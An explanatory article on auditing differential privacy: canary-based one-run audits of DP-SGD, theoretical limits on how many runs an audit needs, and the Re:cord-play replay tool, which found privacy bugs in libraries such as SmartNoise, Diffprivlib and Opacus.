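The number of edges in the output refuted the claimed ε on all six pairs. On the second pair, the highest PageRank score (a measure of a vertex's importance) did not reveal the violation, and neither did the largest number of edges at any vertex on Anybeat. The 99% confidence applies to each combination of pair and statistic separately, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the edge-count results because the result was the same on all six pairs.

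The audit used 200 runs to choose the test and 200 to evaluate it. This was enough because the claimed ε is tiny and the leak is large. With 200 evaluation runs on each graph, an event that occurs in 60% of runs on one and 35% on the other would be enough to refute an ε of 0.1. The same number of runs could not show that ε is above about 3.6, even if the test made no errors.

The paper also gives a formula for the cost of auditing one pair. Let $N_{\text{sel}}$ and $N_{\text{eval}}$ be the numbers of selection and evaluation runs, $T_A$ the time for one run of the program, and $T_s$ the time to compute statistic $s$ on one output. Up to a constant factor, the total is

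$$(N_{\text{sel}} + N_{\text{eval}})\,T_A + \sum_{s}\left[(N_{\text{sel}} + N_{\text{eval}})\,T_s + N_{\text{sel}}^2\right].$$

The squared term is for the threshold search, which checks every candidate threshold against every selection run. With 200 selection runs on each graph that is about 160,000 comparisons per statistic, a negligible amount. (Sorting the scores first would make even a much larger search cheap.)

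The size of the graph affects the audit's running time only through $T_A$ and $T_s$, and $T_s$ can grow quickly. Counting edges takes about 67 times as long on a graph the size of Anybeat as on the first star, and finding the shortest path between every pair of vertices takes about 500 times as long. An auditor who wants to try many statistics therefore has a second reason to prefer small graphs. The paper gives no measured running times.

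### What more runs cannot settle

The graph audit refuted a claim in a few hundred runs, but confirming a claim takes far more. Gilbert and McMillan prove that verifying privacy takes at least as many runs per dataset as breaking it.

Suppose a testing procedure needs $r$ runs on each dataset to distinguish programs that leak no more than claimed from programs that clearly leak more. Take any program that clearly leaks more, and let $D$ and $D'$ be the neighbouring datasets on which it leaks most. An attacker receives $r$ outputs that all came from $D$ or all came from $D'$. The attacker runs the program $r$ more times on $D$ and gives both batches to the testing procedure. If the received outputs came from $D$, both batches have the same distribution and the procedure will probably accept. If they came from $D'$, the batches show the violation and the procedure will probably reject. The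 attacker can therefore probably tell which dataset produced the outputs.

A strong privacy guarantee makes datasets hard to tell apart, so verifying it takes many runs. For a noisy count with a true ε of 0.01, even an ideal attacker needs about 7,400 outputs to guess the right dataset two times in three. An audit that reliably rejects a claim that this program's ε is much smaller must therefore run the program at least that many times on each dataset.

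Gilbert and McMillan also show how many runs an auditor needs when $\delta$ is positive and the auditor knows nothing about the program. If there are $K$ possible outputs, about $K/\alpha^2$ runs per dataset are enough to measure $\delta$ to within $\alpha$, and the number of runs must grow almost in proportion to $K$. It doesn't depend on the number of records, but when the output is a table, it does depend on the number of columns, because each added column increases $K$. For example, fifty synthetic rows with three yes/no columns can form about 264 million different tables, even ignoring row order.

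Practical audits avoid this problem by reducing each output to a single guess, so that $K$ is 2. However, they miss any leak that the guess doesn't reflect, as the graph audit did with some of its statistics.

Even an untrusted description of the program helps the auditor, who can check on paper that the described output probabilities meet the claim, and then test whether the real outputs match the description. The test takes about $\sqrt{K}/\alpha^2$ runs, and for 264 million tables $\sqrt{K}$ is only about 16,000.

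An auditor with a full description can also test pure differential privacy, provided that no output is too rare. If the rarest output has probability $\beta$, estimating ε to within $\alpha$ takes at least on the order of $1/(\beta\alpha^2)$ runs, which is 100,000 for $\beta = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. Knowing only the average outputs doesn't help.

These figures are each for one pair of datasets. To cover more pairs, Gilbert and McMillan consider a weaker guarantee that may fail on a small share $\gamma$ of pairs drawn from ordinary data. An auditor can then test a random sample of roughly $\ln(1/\gamma)/\gamma$ pairs, or about 460 when $\gamma$ is 1%. Without a description of the program, an auditor can practically verify only this weaker guarantee with a positive $\delta$, and only if $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are not too small. The weaker guarantee also leaves out the cases that tight audits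 look for. Ten rows of zeros would hardly ever turn up in a random sample, so a program could leak badly on them and still pass.

### One run with many canaries

Shrinking the data is no use to an auditor who wants to test one particular training run on one particular large dataset. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* offers a way to do this. An ordinary audit flips one coin per run, to decide whether the canary goes in. The one-run audit flips thousands of coins in the same run:

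1. Choose $m$ canaries. All the other records stay in the dataset throughout.
2. Flip a fair coin for each canary, and include those that come up heads.
3. Run the program once.
4. Give each canary a score for how much it seems to have affected the result.
5. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in and the lowest-scoring ones were out. Make no guess about those in the middle.
6. Count the correct guesses and convert the count into a lower bound on ε.

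For DP-SGD, a black-box auditor scores each canary by how much the model's error on it fell during training. A white-box auditor measures how far each update moved the model in the direction of the canary's gradient, and adds this up over all steps.

The last step of the procedure needs a proof because the guesses all depend on the same run. If the program happens to behave unusually, thousands of guesses could be right or wrong together. The audit would show nothing if it handled this in the simplest way, by treating 5,000 canaries as one large change to the data, because that would multiply the permitted ε by 5,000.

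The paper's proof instead fixes the output and reveals the coins one at a time. Before the run, each coin was equally likely to be heads or tails. With $\delta = 0$, including or excluding one canary changes the probability of the output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. By Bayes' rule, a guess about that coin is then right with probability at most $p = e^{\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$, whatever the earlier coins were. This is the same limit as in a repeated-run audit. The probability of getting at least $k$ of $r$ guesses right is therefore no higher, for any $k$, than the probability of at least $k$ heads in $r$ independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The auditor reports the largest ε at which this bound gives a probability of only 5% for at least as many correct guesses as were observed.

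Randomised response, an old survey technique, reaches this limit exactly. It records each person's true yes or no answer with probability $p$ and the opposite answer otherwise. At an ε of 4, $p$ is 98.2%. If 98.2% of 10,000 guesses are right, the lower bound on ε is 3.87.

The paper then audits a Wide ResNet trained with DP-SGD on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. It uses 5,000 canary gradients, each confined to a different parameter, and an auditor who sees every step. At claimed epsilon values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The two-run audit by Nasr and colleagues, on the same kind of model and data, gave lower bounds of 3.40 and 5.80 at claimed values of 4 and 8. The one-run figures are slightly too high, because the paper varies the number of guesses on the same run and reports the highest bound.

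The canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76% at an ε of 8. An owner who doesn't want to release a model trained with 5,000 canaries has to train another without them, so the audit then requires a full extra training run.

Black-box audits with real images as canaries did worse. Adding ordinary training images significantly lowered their bounds, unlike in the white-box audits. An intermediate number of canaries worked best, because too few gave too little evidence and the model could not memorise all of a large set. The paper leaves open whether larger datasets protect people from an attacker who sees only the final model, or whether better attacks would remove the difference.

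### Why the bound can stay loose

The bound is loose even when the attack is ideal, so weak attacks are only part of the explanation. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* shows this with a calculation. For each of 100,000 canaries, a program publishes +1 if the canary is included and −1 if it is not, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. At a δ of $10^{-5}$, the true ε is 4.38. The audit does best when it guesses only for the 1,510 canaries with the most extreme scores. It gets 1,439 of them right, which gives a lower bound of 2.675 on ε.

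These counts explain the loss of the other 1.7. A success rate of 1,439 in 1,510, or 95.3%, corresponds to an ε of 3.01. Allowing for sampling error lowers this to about 2.81, and allowing for δ lowers it further to 2.675.

The first loss, from 4.38 to 3.01, is by far the largest. As in audits with many runs, it arises because the outputs that determine ε under Gaussian noise are very rare. Guessing about fewer canaries raises the success rate but also the sampling error.

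Even a small δ can require a substantial allowance. With $m$ canaries, δ permits up to $2m\delta$ extra correct guesses on average, which is 2 in this example. A contrived program could produce no extra correct guesses in 19 runs out of 20 and 40 in the twentieth. An auditor with only one run and a 5% allowed error rate has to account for such a program. The paper describes these programs as pathological and unlikely in practice, but reports no obvious general way to rule them out.

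### Testing the whole privacy curve

*Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2024) addresses both problems by testing more than a single pair of ε and δ. A program has a curve of such pairs, since a larger δ always allows a smaller ε. An equivalent curve, called $f$, gives the lowest possible false negative rate at each false positive rate. The μ-GDP formula for audits with many runs uses the Gaussian version of this curve.

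Their main result limits the probability $p_i$ of exactly $i$ correct guesses. If the auditor guesses about at most $c$ of the $m$ canaries, then for any set $T$ of whole numbers from 1 to $c$,

$$\sum_{i \in T} \frac{i}{m}\,p_i \;\le\; 1 - f\!\left(\sum_{i \in T} \frac{c - i + 1}{m}\,p_{i-1}\right).$$

This comes from turning over the coin of one canary that the auditor guessed wrongly. For the same output, the guess is now right, so the number of correct guesses rises from $i - 1$ to $i$. Turning the coin over only adds or removes one record, so the privacy curve limits how much more likely the output can become.

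To look for a contradiction, the auditor assumes that the observed number of correct guesses, or more, had a probability of at least 5%. The auditor then uses this inequality to work out how likely one fewer correct guess must be, then two fewer, down to none. If the probabilities add up to more than 1, the assumption was false and the auditor rejects the claimed curve. To get an empirical ε, the auditor repeats the test for a family of curves, such as those of Gaussian noise at different strengths, and reports the strongest privacy level that the test does not reject.

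The improvement can be large. In the example with the 2.675 bound, the same counts support an ε of about 4.1 if the auditor can assume that the noise is Gaussian and the guesses are independent. Mahloujifar and colleagues don't need the guesses to be independent, and they describe their bounds in an equivalent example as tight at every confidence level and every δ they tried.

They also varied the number of canaries from 100 to 10 million. As the number grew, their bound kept improving, but the older one eventually got worse. This is probably because the older method's allowance for δ, $2m\delta$, grows with the number of canaries, $m$. With 10 million canaries and a δ of $10^{-5}$, it allows for 200 extra correct guesses on average.

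On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 canary gradients and a white-box auditor, Mahloujifar and colleagues again got higher lower bounds than the older method did. The canaries reduced accuracy from 80% to 77% at an ε of 8. They acknowledge that their bounds are still below the proven ε.

Their method can also work with fewer canaries. For each position, the auditor picks one of $k$ alternatives instead of including or excluding a canary, and later guesses which one was picked. With 50 alternatives, a blind guess is right only 2% of the time, so each correct guess is stronger evidence of a leak.

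The empirical ε depends on the chosen family of curves. If an auditor assumes Gaussian curves but the program's real curve has another shape, the reported ε can be badly wrong, as happened earlier when the μ-GDP formula was applied to Laplace noise. Rejecting one specific claimed curve doesn't carry this risk.

### When one run can be tight

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* proves, for pure differential privacy, that better statistics can't remove the gap for every program. An audit with many runs on the right pair of datasets approaches the true ε of any program as the number of runs increases, but a one-run audit approaches it only for some programs, however many canaries the auditor uses and however good the guesses are. The paper identifies three obstacles and illustrates each with a program that provides no privacy.

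The first program picks one record at random and publishes it. In a one-run audit with 5,000 canaries, the auditor learns about one of them and has to guess at random for the rest. Guessing only about the published canary doesn't help, because a single correct guess could easily be luck. The leak is easy to detect with a pair of small datasets. If the target is one of four records, it appears in about 2,500 of 10,000 runs, whereas if it is one of 50,000, it will probably not appear in any of them.

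The second program usually publishes nothing, but with a small probability $q$ it publishes the whole dataset. A one-run auditor's average accuracy is $1/2 + q/2$, which is 51% when $q$ is 2%. Over 1,000 runs with the same $q$, an auditor would see the whole dataset about 20 times. This obstacle affects any audit that uses few runs.

The third program takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. An auditor who knows every record except the target can work out the target with certainty. In a one-run audit, the auditor doesn't know the other canaries' coins either, so they learn nothing about any single canary from the output. The paper calls this interference. It credits the term to Xiang and colleagues, who noticed the same obstacle at about the same time while studying one-run audits with information theory.

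Interference also makes a one-run audit of the noisy count ineffective. With 1,000 canaries, the coin flips make the exact count vary with a standard deviation of about 16, while the Laplace noise for an ε of 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4. The auditor would correctly guess whether a canary was included about 51% of the time, although the guarantee allows up to 73%. The same program's privacy loss reaches the full ε on the datasets [0,0,0] and [0,0,0,0].

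The paper proves that one-run audits are tight for programs that reach their worst leakage often enough, and in a way that the auditor can isolate for each record. Randomised response qualifies because it treats each person's answer separately. DP-SGD adds all the gradients together, so interference remains a serious problem. Putting each canary's gradient in a different parameter reduces it, which helps explain why gradient canaries did so much better than real images. In a model with far more parameters than canaries, each of 5,000 canaries can have its own parameter, whereas a noisy count combines them all in one number.

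### Few runs, an unmodified program and a tight result

The title of the 2025 survey by Annamalai, Balle and colleagues names three aims for an audit. It should be efficient, which usually means few runs. It should be end-to-end, testing the whole program as people use it. And it should be tight. These audits show how far each aim has come:

| Mechanism | Runs | What the auditor changed or fixed | Result |
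|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response (calculation) | 1 | Nothing | 3.87 of 4 |
| DP-SGD, one run | 1 | Inserted gradients | 1.8 of 4 |
| DP-SGD, scored at every step | About 2 | Inserted gradients, and assumed correct sampling | 3.40 of 4 |
| DP-SGD, final models on 1,000 photographs | 200 | Chose the starting parameters | 6.95 of 10 |
| PrivBayes (Hazy), two-record pair | 10,000 | Fixed which columns to model together | 3.35 of 4 |
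| PrivDPR, graphs | A few hundred | Nothing in the algorithm | Claim refuted |

Only randomised response achieves all three aims. The one-run audit with real images comes close to testing DP-SGD as people use it, but is loose. Scoring every step is nearly tight and takes few runs, but does not test the sampling of batches. The audit of final models on 1,000 photographs was probably tight too, but it needed many more runs and put every record in every batch.

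The tight audits of PrivBayes and MST needed many runs and a modified program. For simpler programs such as the noisy count, a small pair of neighbouring datasets lets the auditor get a tight result without modifying the program, but this still takes many runs.

Many runs on a small dataset may still take little time in total, because each run can be so short. In the hypothetical example with start-up time, 10,000 runs on four records take 2.8 hours, the same as one run on 10 million records. Without start-up time, they take 40 seconds. For a program that adds many records into a few numbers, the small dataset can give a tighter audit in less time. For a large model, the many small runs can take longer than one run on a large dataset, since even a training run on four records has to update every parameter at every step.

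*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* suggests combining the two strategies by using several runs with many canaries in each. Repetition would help with rare outputs. A program that publishes its whole dataset 2% of the time has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 runs. Repetition would not remove interference, because the auditor still wouldn't know the other canaries' coins in any run. To reduce interference, the auditor has to use fewer canaries per run, and with a single canary and known data the procedure becomes an ordinary audit of one pair of neighbouring datasets.

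## Software bugs that small test datasets catch and miss

The audits so far test a program mainly through its outputs, which usually takes many runs and doesn't locate the fault. Most privacy bugs are in the ordinary code around the noise, such as a clipping step whose result the program never uses. An auditor with access to the source can check that code directly, and on a small dataset two runs are often enough. The size and contents of the dataset still determine which faults can appear.

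### Two runs with the noise frozen

Re:cord-play, the tool that Cebere and colleagues published in 2026, relies on the way most private programs are built. They alternate between noisy steps, such as the Laplace mechanism, and ordinary code that prepares the inputs or processes the noisy results. Private data should affect only the exact inputs to the noisy steps, and by no more than the declared sensitivity. The tool tests this in four stages:

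1. The developer marks each noisy step in the source code, along with any value that should not depend on the data.
2. The tool runs the program on one dataset. At each noisy step it records the type of step, its settings, the exact input, the noisy output and the state of the random number generator.
3. It runs the program on the neighbouring dataset. At each noisy step it checks that the type and settings match the record and saves the new exact input. It then returns the old noisy output instead of drawing new noise, and resets the random number generator to its recorded state.
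4. It measures how far apart the two exact inputs are at each step and compares the distance with the declared sensitivity.

Suppose a program doubles a count before adding noise but still declares a sensitivity of 1. On [0,0,0], the exact input to the Laplace mechanism is 6, and the noisy output might be 6.8. On [0,0,0,0], the exact input is 8, and the program again receives 6.8 as the noisy output. The exact inputs differ by 2, which exceeds the declared sensitivity, and the tool can identify the call where this happened.

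The outputs have to stay frozen because later code may depend on them. For example, a program might use a noisy count to decide which column to examine next. With fresh noise, the two runs could pick different columns even if the code were correct. Erb and Fitzsimons explain in *Research post* that freezing the outputs removes this source of difference, so any remaining difference comes from the data.

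An ordinary black-box audit would also catch the doubled count, typically with about 200 runs on each dataset. Replay has a greater advantage when errors are small. If the program multiplied the count by 1.05 instead of 2, the true ε would be 1.05 against a claimed 1, and a black-box audit would need roughly 15,000 runs on each dataset to detect the error. Replay would still need two runs, because it compares 3.15 with 4.2 and has no sampling error.

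### Testing each noisy step alone

Replay assumes that the noisy steps are correct. For steps that a developer has written from scratch, Cebere and colleagues add a statistical test, Re:cord-play-sample. It takes the two exact inputs recorded at a step, runs only that step many times on each, and trains a classifier to tell the outputs apart. From the classifier's errors, the tool estimates the same error curve $f(\alpha)$ that Mahloujifar and colleagues test in one run, and calculates the $\delta$ that goes with each ε:

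$$\delta(\varepsilon) = 1 - \min_{\alpha}\left(e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + f(\alpha)\right).$$

This is the earlier limit on the two error rates, solved for $\delta$. A numerical accountant then combines the estimates for all steps into one ε for the whole program. If a step comes from a trusted library, the accountant can use that step's known privacy loss instead of an estimate.

The output of a single step is often one number, and Erb and Fitzsimons say that a few thousand samples are enough in that case. That is plausible for finding noise half as large as it should be, but not for measuring rare events. The example in the paper uses 100,000 samples and a $\delta$ of $10^{-6}$, but an output that appears only once in those samples already has a frequency ten times $\delta$. Cebere and colleagues also give no confidence interval for the combined ε, so a correct program can come out slightly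 above its claimed ε by chance. A poor classifier can also make a faulty program look safe.

Adding up the losses from each step can also overstate the total. If a program publishes noisy counts for five separate age groups, one added person changes only one count, so if each count has an ε of 1, the total loss is also 1. An accountant that adds the declared losses without checking whether the groups overlap would report 5. The developer can avoid this by marking all five counts as a single noisy step.

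### Why small tables suffice, and what access the tool needs

Cebere and colleagues typically tested on random tables of about 200 records and two columns, with values drawn from small integer ranges. They made neighbouring tables by removing a record, duplicating one, or adding one with unusual values, such as those outside the existing range or close to the largest number the computer can store.

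The small table keeps each run short, but most of the time saved comes from needing so few runs. At the speed Annamalai and colleagues measured for MST, two runs take five and a half minutes on one core, whereas their 10,000 runs took the equivalent of 19 days. The sampling version repeats only the noisy steps, not the slow work of preparing their inputs or fitting a model to their results.

However, the tool needs more access than a black-box audit. The developer must be able to edit the source code and to save and restore the state of the random number generator. Without this control, the two runs could diverge by chance, because private programs use randomness for more than noise. DP-SGD, for example, also uses it to choose batches. The tool therefore can't test programs that take their randomness from hardware, unless the tester can substitute another source. Distributed systems are also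 difficult to test, because many machines would have to synchronize their random numbers.

### Thirteen findings in twelve libraries

The audit found faults in eight of the 12 libraries:

| Library | Fault | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Computes a covariance from unclipped data | Replay |
| SmartNoise SQL | Omits a logarithm when adding up the privacy loss | Sampling |
| dpmm (AIM and PrivBayes) | Reads each column's range from the data | Replay |
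| Private-PGM (JAM) | Understates the sensitivity of a score | Replay |
| Synthcity (PrivBayes) | Branches on an exact private score | Replay |
| Synthcity (PrivBayes) | Can set the noise to zero | Both |
| Diffprivlib (linear regression) | Uses the lower bound of a range twice | Replay |
| Diffprivlib (logistic regression) | Reads the list of classes from the data | Replay |
| MOSTLY AI | Spends ε twice but reports it once | Sampling |
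| MOSTLY AI | Branches on whether any sequence is longer than one | Replay |
| MOSTLY AI | Branches on the number of distinct values | Replay |
| Opacus | Scales its updates by a number that depends on the dataset size | Replay |

(Counting the two dpmm programs separately gives 13.)

One of the 13 bugs does not cause a privacy leak. SmartNoise SQL uses $1/\delta$ in a formula that should contain $\ln(1/\delta)$. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, that term is 100,000 instead of 11.5. The formula's result is so large that the software always uses a more cautious formula instead and reports more privacy loss than it needs to.

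The Opacus bug had been in a public bug report for more than two years, although Erb and Fitzsimons call all 13 bugs previously unknown. The programs may contain more bugs, because the team generally stopped auditing a program after finding one.

Synthcity's zero-noise bug is easier to trigger with a narrow table. The noise is proportional to the number of columns minus $K$, a setting that limits how many other columns can help predict each one. The noise disappears in a two-column table when $K$ is 2, but a 50-column table would need a $K$ of 50, which few users would choose.

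### Bugs that need the right extreme value

SmartNoise's covariance function makes a clipped copy of the data but computes the covariance from the original, while scaling the noise as if it had used the copy. If all the values in a test table are within the clipping limits, the copy and the original are identical, so the test misses the bug.

Variance, the simplest kind of covariance, shows how large the error can be. Suppose a dataset has 200 records of 0, the code is supposed to clip values to between 0 and 1, and one record of 1,000 is added. With clipping, the variance rises from 0 to about 0.005. Without it, the variance rises to about 4,950, a million times the largest change that the noise is meant to hide. With a million zeros instead of 200, both changes are smaller but the ratio is still a million. A small dataset therefore represents a large one well in this case, provided that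 it includes an outlier.

Diffprivlib's linear regression adds noise to the sum of the squares of each input variable. If a variable lies between $L$ and $U$, one record can change that sum by up to $\max(|L|, |U|)^2$, but the code computes $\max(|L|, |L|)^2$. For a variable between 0 and 10, it therefore sets the sensitivity to 0, which calls for no noise, instead of 100. Comparing [0,0,0] with [0,0,0,10] exposes the bug because the exact sums are 0 and 100.

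If the range runs from −10 to 10, the code correctly returns 100. A developer who tested only symmetric ranges would never find the bug, whatever the size of the dataset, so tests need to vary their settings as much as their data.

Many programs also handle missing and infinite values incorrectly. Python represents an invalid number as NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another value returns false. Code that replaces every value above 1 with 1 therefore leaves NaN unchanged. The sum of [0,0,0,NaN] is NaN, and it stays NaN after the program adds noise, so the output shows that the fourth record was present. In tests of ten programs from six libraries, seven mishandled both NaN and infinite values.

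### A leak that depends on the number of records

Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, divides each noisy sum of gradients by the expected batch size. It calculates this from the number of records $N$ and the number of batches. If the user asks for batches of $B$ records, and the last batch may be partly empty, the divisor is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{\lceil N/B \rceil} \right\rfloor,$$

where the outer brackets mean rounding down and the inner ones rounding up. Under add/remove adjacency, $N$ is private, so this number should not depend on it.

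Cebere and colleagues write that the leak shrinks as the dataset grows, and describe it as a violation for small datasets. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* disputes this and argues that the true guarantee can be much weaker than the standard one even on large datasets. Putting numbers into the formula shows that both can be right:

| Records | Divisor for batches of 10 | Divisor for batches of 100 |
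|---|---|---|
| 200 → 201 | 10 → 9 | 100 → 67 |
| 10,000 → 10,001 | 10 → 9 | 100 → 99 |
| 1,000,000 → 1,000,001 | 10 → 9 | 100 → 99 |

With batches of 100, a test on 200 records greatly overstates the change with 10,000. With batches of 10, rounding makes the change the same at every size in the table. Without rounding, going from 10,000 records to 10,001 would change the divisor from 10 to 9.991. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Opacus introduced the rounding in version 1.5.

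How much the divisor reveals depends on the number of parameters in the model. Suppose all the gradients are zero, so each update is only noise. Dividing by 9 instead of 10 makes the noise 11% larger in every parameter. That is hard to see in one parameter, but an attacker who knows the intended noise level can average over many. With 1,000 parameters, the attacker would identify the right dataset about 99% of the time from a single update. Reaching the same accuracy takes about 110,000 parameters when the divisor changes from 100 to 99. For the unrounded change from 10 to 9.991, it takes about 14 million, which is fewer than many modern networks have.

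*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* likewise found that the measured leakage grew with the number of values in the output. It audited four published training methods, three of which rely on Opacus, and all four leaked more than the standard guarantee allows. These tight audits used small datasets because large ones would have taken too much computation, so the evidence for large datasets comes from calculation rather than measurement.

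A replay test can find the changed divisor, but to measure how much it matters, the developer has to repeat the comparison with the dataset size, batch size and model intended for use. Even with those settings, the result depends on which pair of datasets is compared. With batches of 10, both 10,003 and 10,004 records give a divisor of 9, so that pair shows no leak. Cebere and colleagues suggest that users supply the dataset size themselves if it is public, or use some of the privacy budget to get a noisy estimate of it.

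### Code that changes above a threshold

MOSTLY AI's synthetic data engine counts the distinct values in a numeric column without adding noise, then compares the count with a threshold of about 100. If the count is below the threshold, the engine runs an extra step that counts how often each value occurs. Anyone who learns whether that step ran also learns whether the number of distinct values is below the threshold.

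No pair of datasets with three or four records can reveal this bug, because both datasets fall below the threshold. A 200-record table also fails to reveal it if the values come from too small a range. The smallest pair that works has 99 records with distinct values in one dataset, and the same records plus one with a hundredth value in the other. A developer who knows the threshold can test for the bug in two runs.

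Finding an unknown threshold is harder. The developer could test every size in turn, but binary search is faster if the program takes one path with few distinct values and another with many. If the paths differ between one value and a million, for example, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range finds a threshold in about 20 more runs. This fails if the program returns to its original path at the larger size. The developer could also make the threshold a setting and lower it to 3 for the test, to check the branch quickly on a tiny dataset.

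The same engine has a bug that is easier to find with small datasets than with large ones. It uses ε to estimate a column's range and another ε to find its common values, but reports only one ε. When a column has few distinct values, both steps run and the engine uses 2ε in total. An auditor who tested only a large column of varied numbers could miss the bug.

Ding and colleagues mention large inputs as a weak point, and these can take very long to test. For example, a hypothetical eight-bit counter can hold at most 255, and the next record resets it to 0. Replay on 255 and 256 records would show that the exact answers differ by 255 instead of 1. A signed 32-bit counter overflows only after 2,147,483,647 records. At one millisecond per record, each run would take 25 days, so replay would take 50 days and a black-box audit with 10,000 runs about 680 years. Testing the counting code on its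 own, starting from a count just below the limit, would be far quicker.

### Failures that almost never happen

Some programs violate privacy on a tiny dataset, but only in rare runs. Ding and colleagues give an example that outputs 1 with probability $e^{-9}$, or about once in 8,100 runs, when its input is [1]. Otherwise it outputs 0, and on every other input it always outputs 0. An output of 1 therefore identifies the input with certainty, which violates pure differential privacy at every ε. (A guarantee with a $\delta$ of at least 0.00012 would allow it.)

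Unless the claimed ε is large, showing this statistically would take far fewer than the billions of runs that Ding and colleagues say are needed. With 500,000 runs on each of [1] and [0], the auditor would typically see about 62 outputs of 1 from [1] and none from [0]. At 95% confidence, that gives a lower bound on ε of about 2.6, enough to refute a claim of 1 or 2. A billion runs on each would raise the bound only to about 10.4.

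Their own tool can make 500,000 runs quickly, but it would still miss the bug in this example. Its fixed patterns don't include the pair [1] and [0], and its filter for rare events would discard an event that occurs only about 12 times in the search's 100,000 runs. An auditor who supplied the pair by hand and removed the filter could find the bug in seconds.

The tool did catch one program whose violations are rare, a version of the sparse vector technique that publishes the noisy number itself when it exceeds the threshold. The tool detected the violation from outputs with nine "below" answers followed by a number between −2.4 and 2.4. The p-values were erratic, but for every claimed ε they stayed low at tested values above the claim.

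Black-box testing is impractical for much rarer failures. An auditor needs about $3/p$ runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability $p$ at least once. That is about 24,000 runs for $p = e^{-9}$ and about 1.5 billion for $p = e^{-20}$.

Access to the code can remove the need for many runs. In the example from Ding and colleagues, the program rarely outputs 1, but in every run it checks whether its input is [1]. If the developer marks the result of that check as a value that must not depend on the data, replaying the program on [1] and [0] exposes the fault in two runs, however rare the output is. The developer still has to think to mark that value and test that input. Erb and Fitzsimons are looking into static taint analysis, which traces private data through the source code and could flag such a check automatically, without running the program twice.

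### What a passed test supports

A passed replay test shows only that the marked values stayed the same and the inputs stayed within their declared sensitivity for one pair of datasets, with particular settings and one sequence of noisy outputs. Different noise could make the program take a different branch. If a faulty branch is reached once in 10,000 runs, 100 replays with fresh random seeds have only about a 1% chance of reaching it.

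The four libraries that passed the audit could still contain bugs. The team tested only the clustering program in Google's differential privacy library and only MST and AIM in OpenDP, so the results provide little evidence about the rest of either library. They also do not rule out faults inside the trusted noisy steps, such as the floating-point problems described earlier.

A failed test is stronger evidence. Cebere and colleagues say that a failure always corresponds to a concrete error in the code, although they acknowledge that a data-dependent calculation might not affect the output. Whether a test fails may depend on the definition of neighbours. For example, using the exact number of records breaks only an add/remove guarantee. Erb and Fitzsimons found that confusing the two definitions caused a surprising number of the bugs.

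### Privacy tests as routine software checks

Most software teams run automatic tests whenever someone changes the code. Re:cord-play works with pytest, a standard Python testing tool, so a privacy check can run alongside these tests. The developer marks a library's noisy steps once and then writes a short test for each pair of datasets.

The bug in JAM, a synthetic data generator in the Private-PGM library, shows why such tests are worth repeating. JAM chooses what to measure using a score that is the difference between two errors. Replacing one record can change each error by 2, in opposite directions, so the score's sensitivity is 4. The original research code used the correct value. The bug seems to have appeared when JAM moved to Private-PGM, and a replay test on a suitable pair of datasets would have failed immediately.

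Replay suits frequent use because it is fast and has no statistical error. Sampling tests need more care. A team that runs many of them every day will get regular false alarms, and developers soon learn to ignore tests that raise them. The team could run the sampling tests less often, require stronger evidence before a test fails, or repeat each failed test on fresh runs.

Erb and Fitzsimons report that all the audits together took only a few days, even though the team was unfamiliar with the code's internals, and that the maintainers of several audited libraries have since agreed to add the tests to their routine checks. When someone finds a bug by other means, they can then add a pair of datasets that exposes it to the collection, such as a pair that includes a column with 99 distinct values or a record containing NaN.
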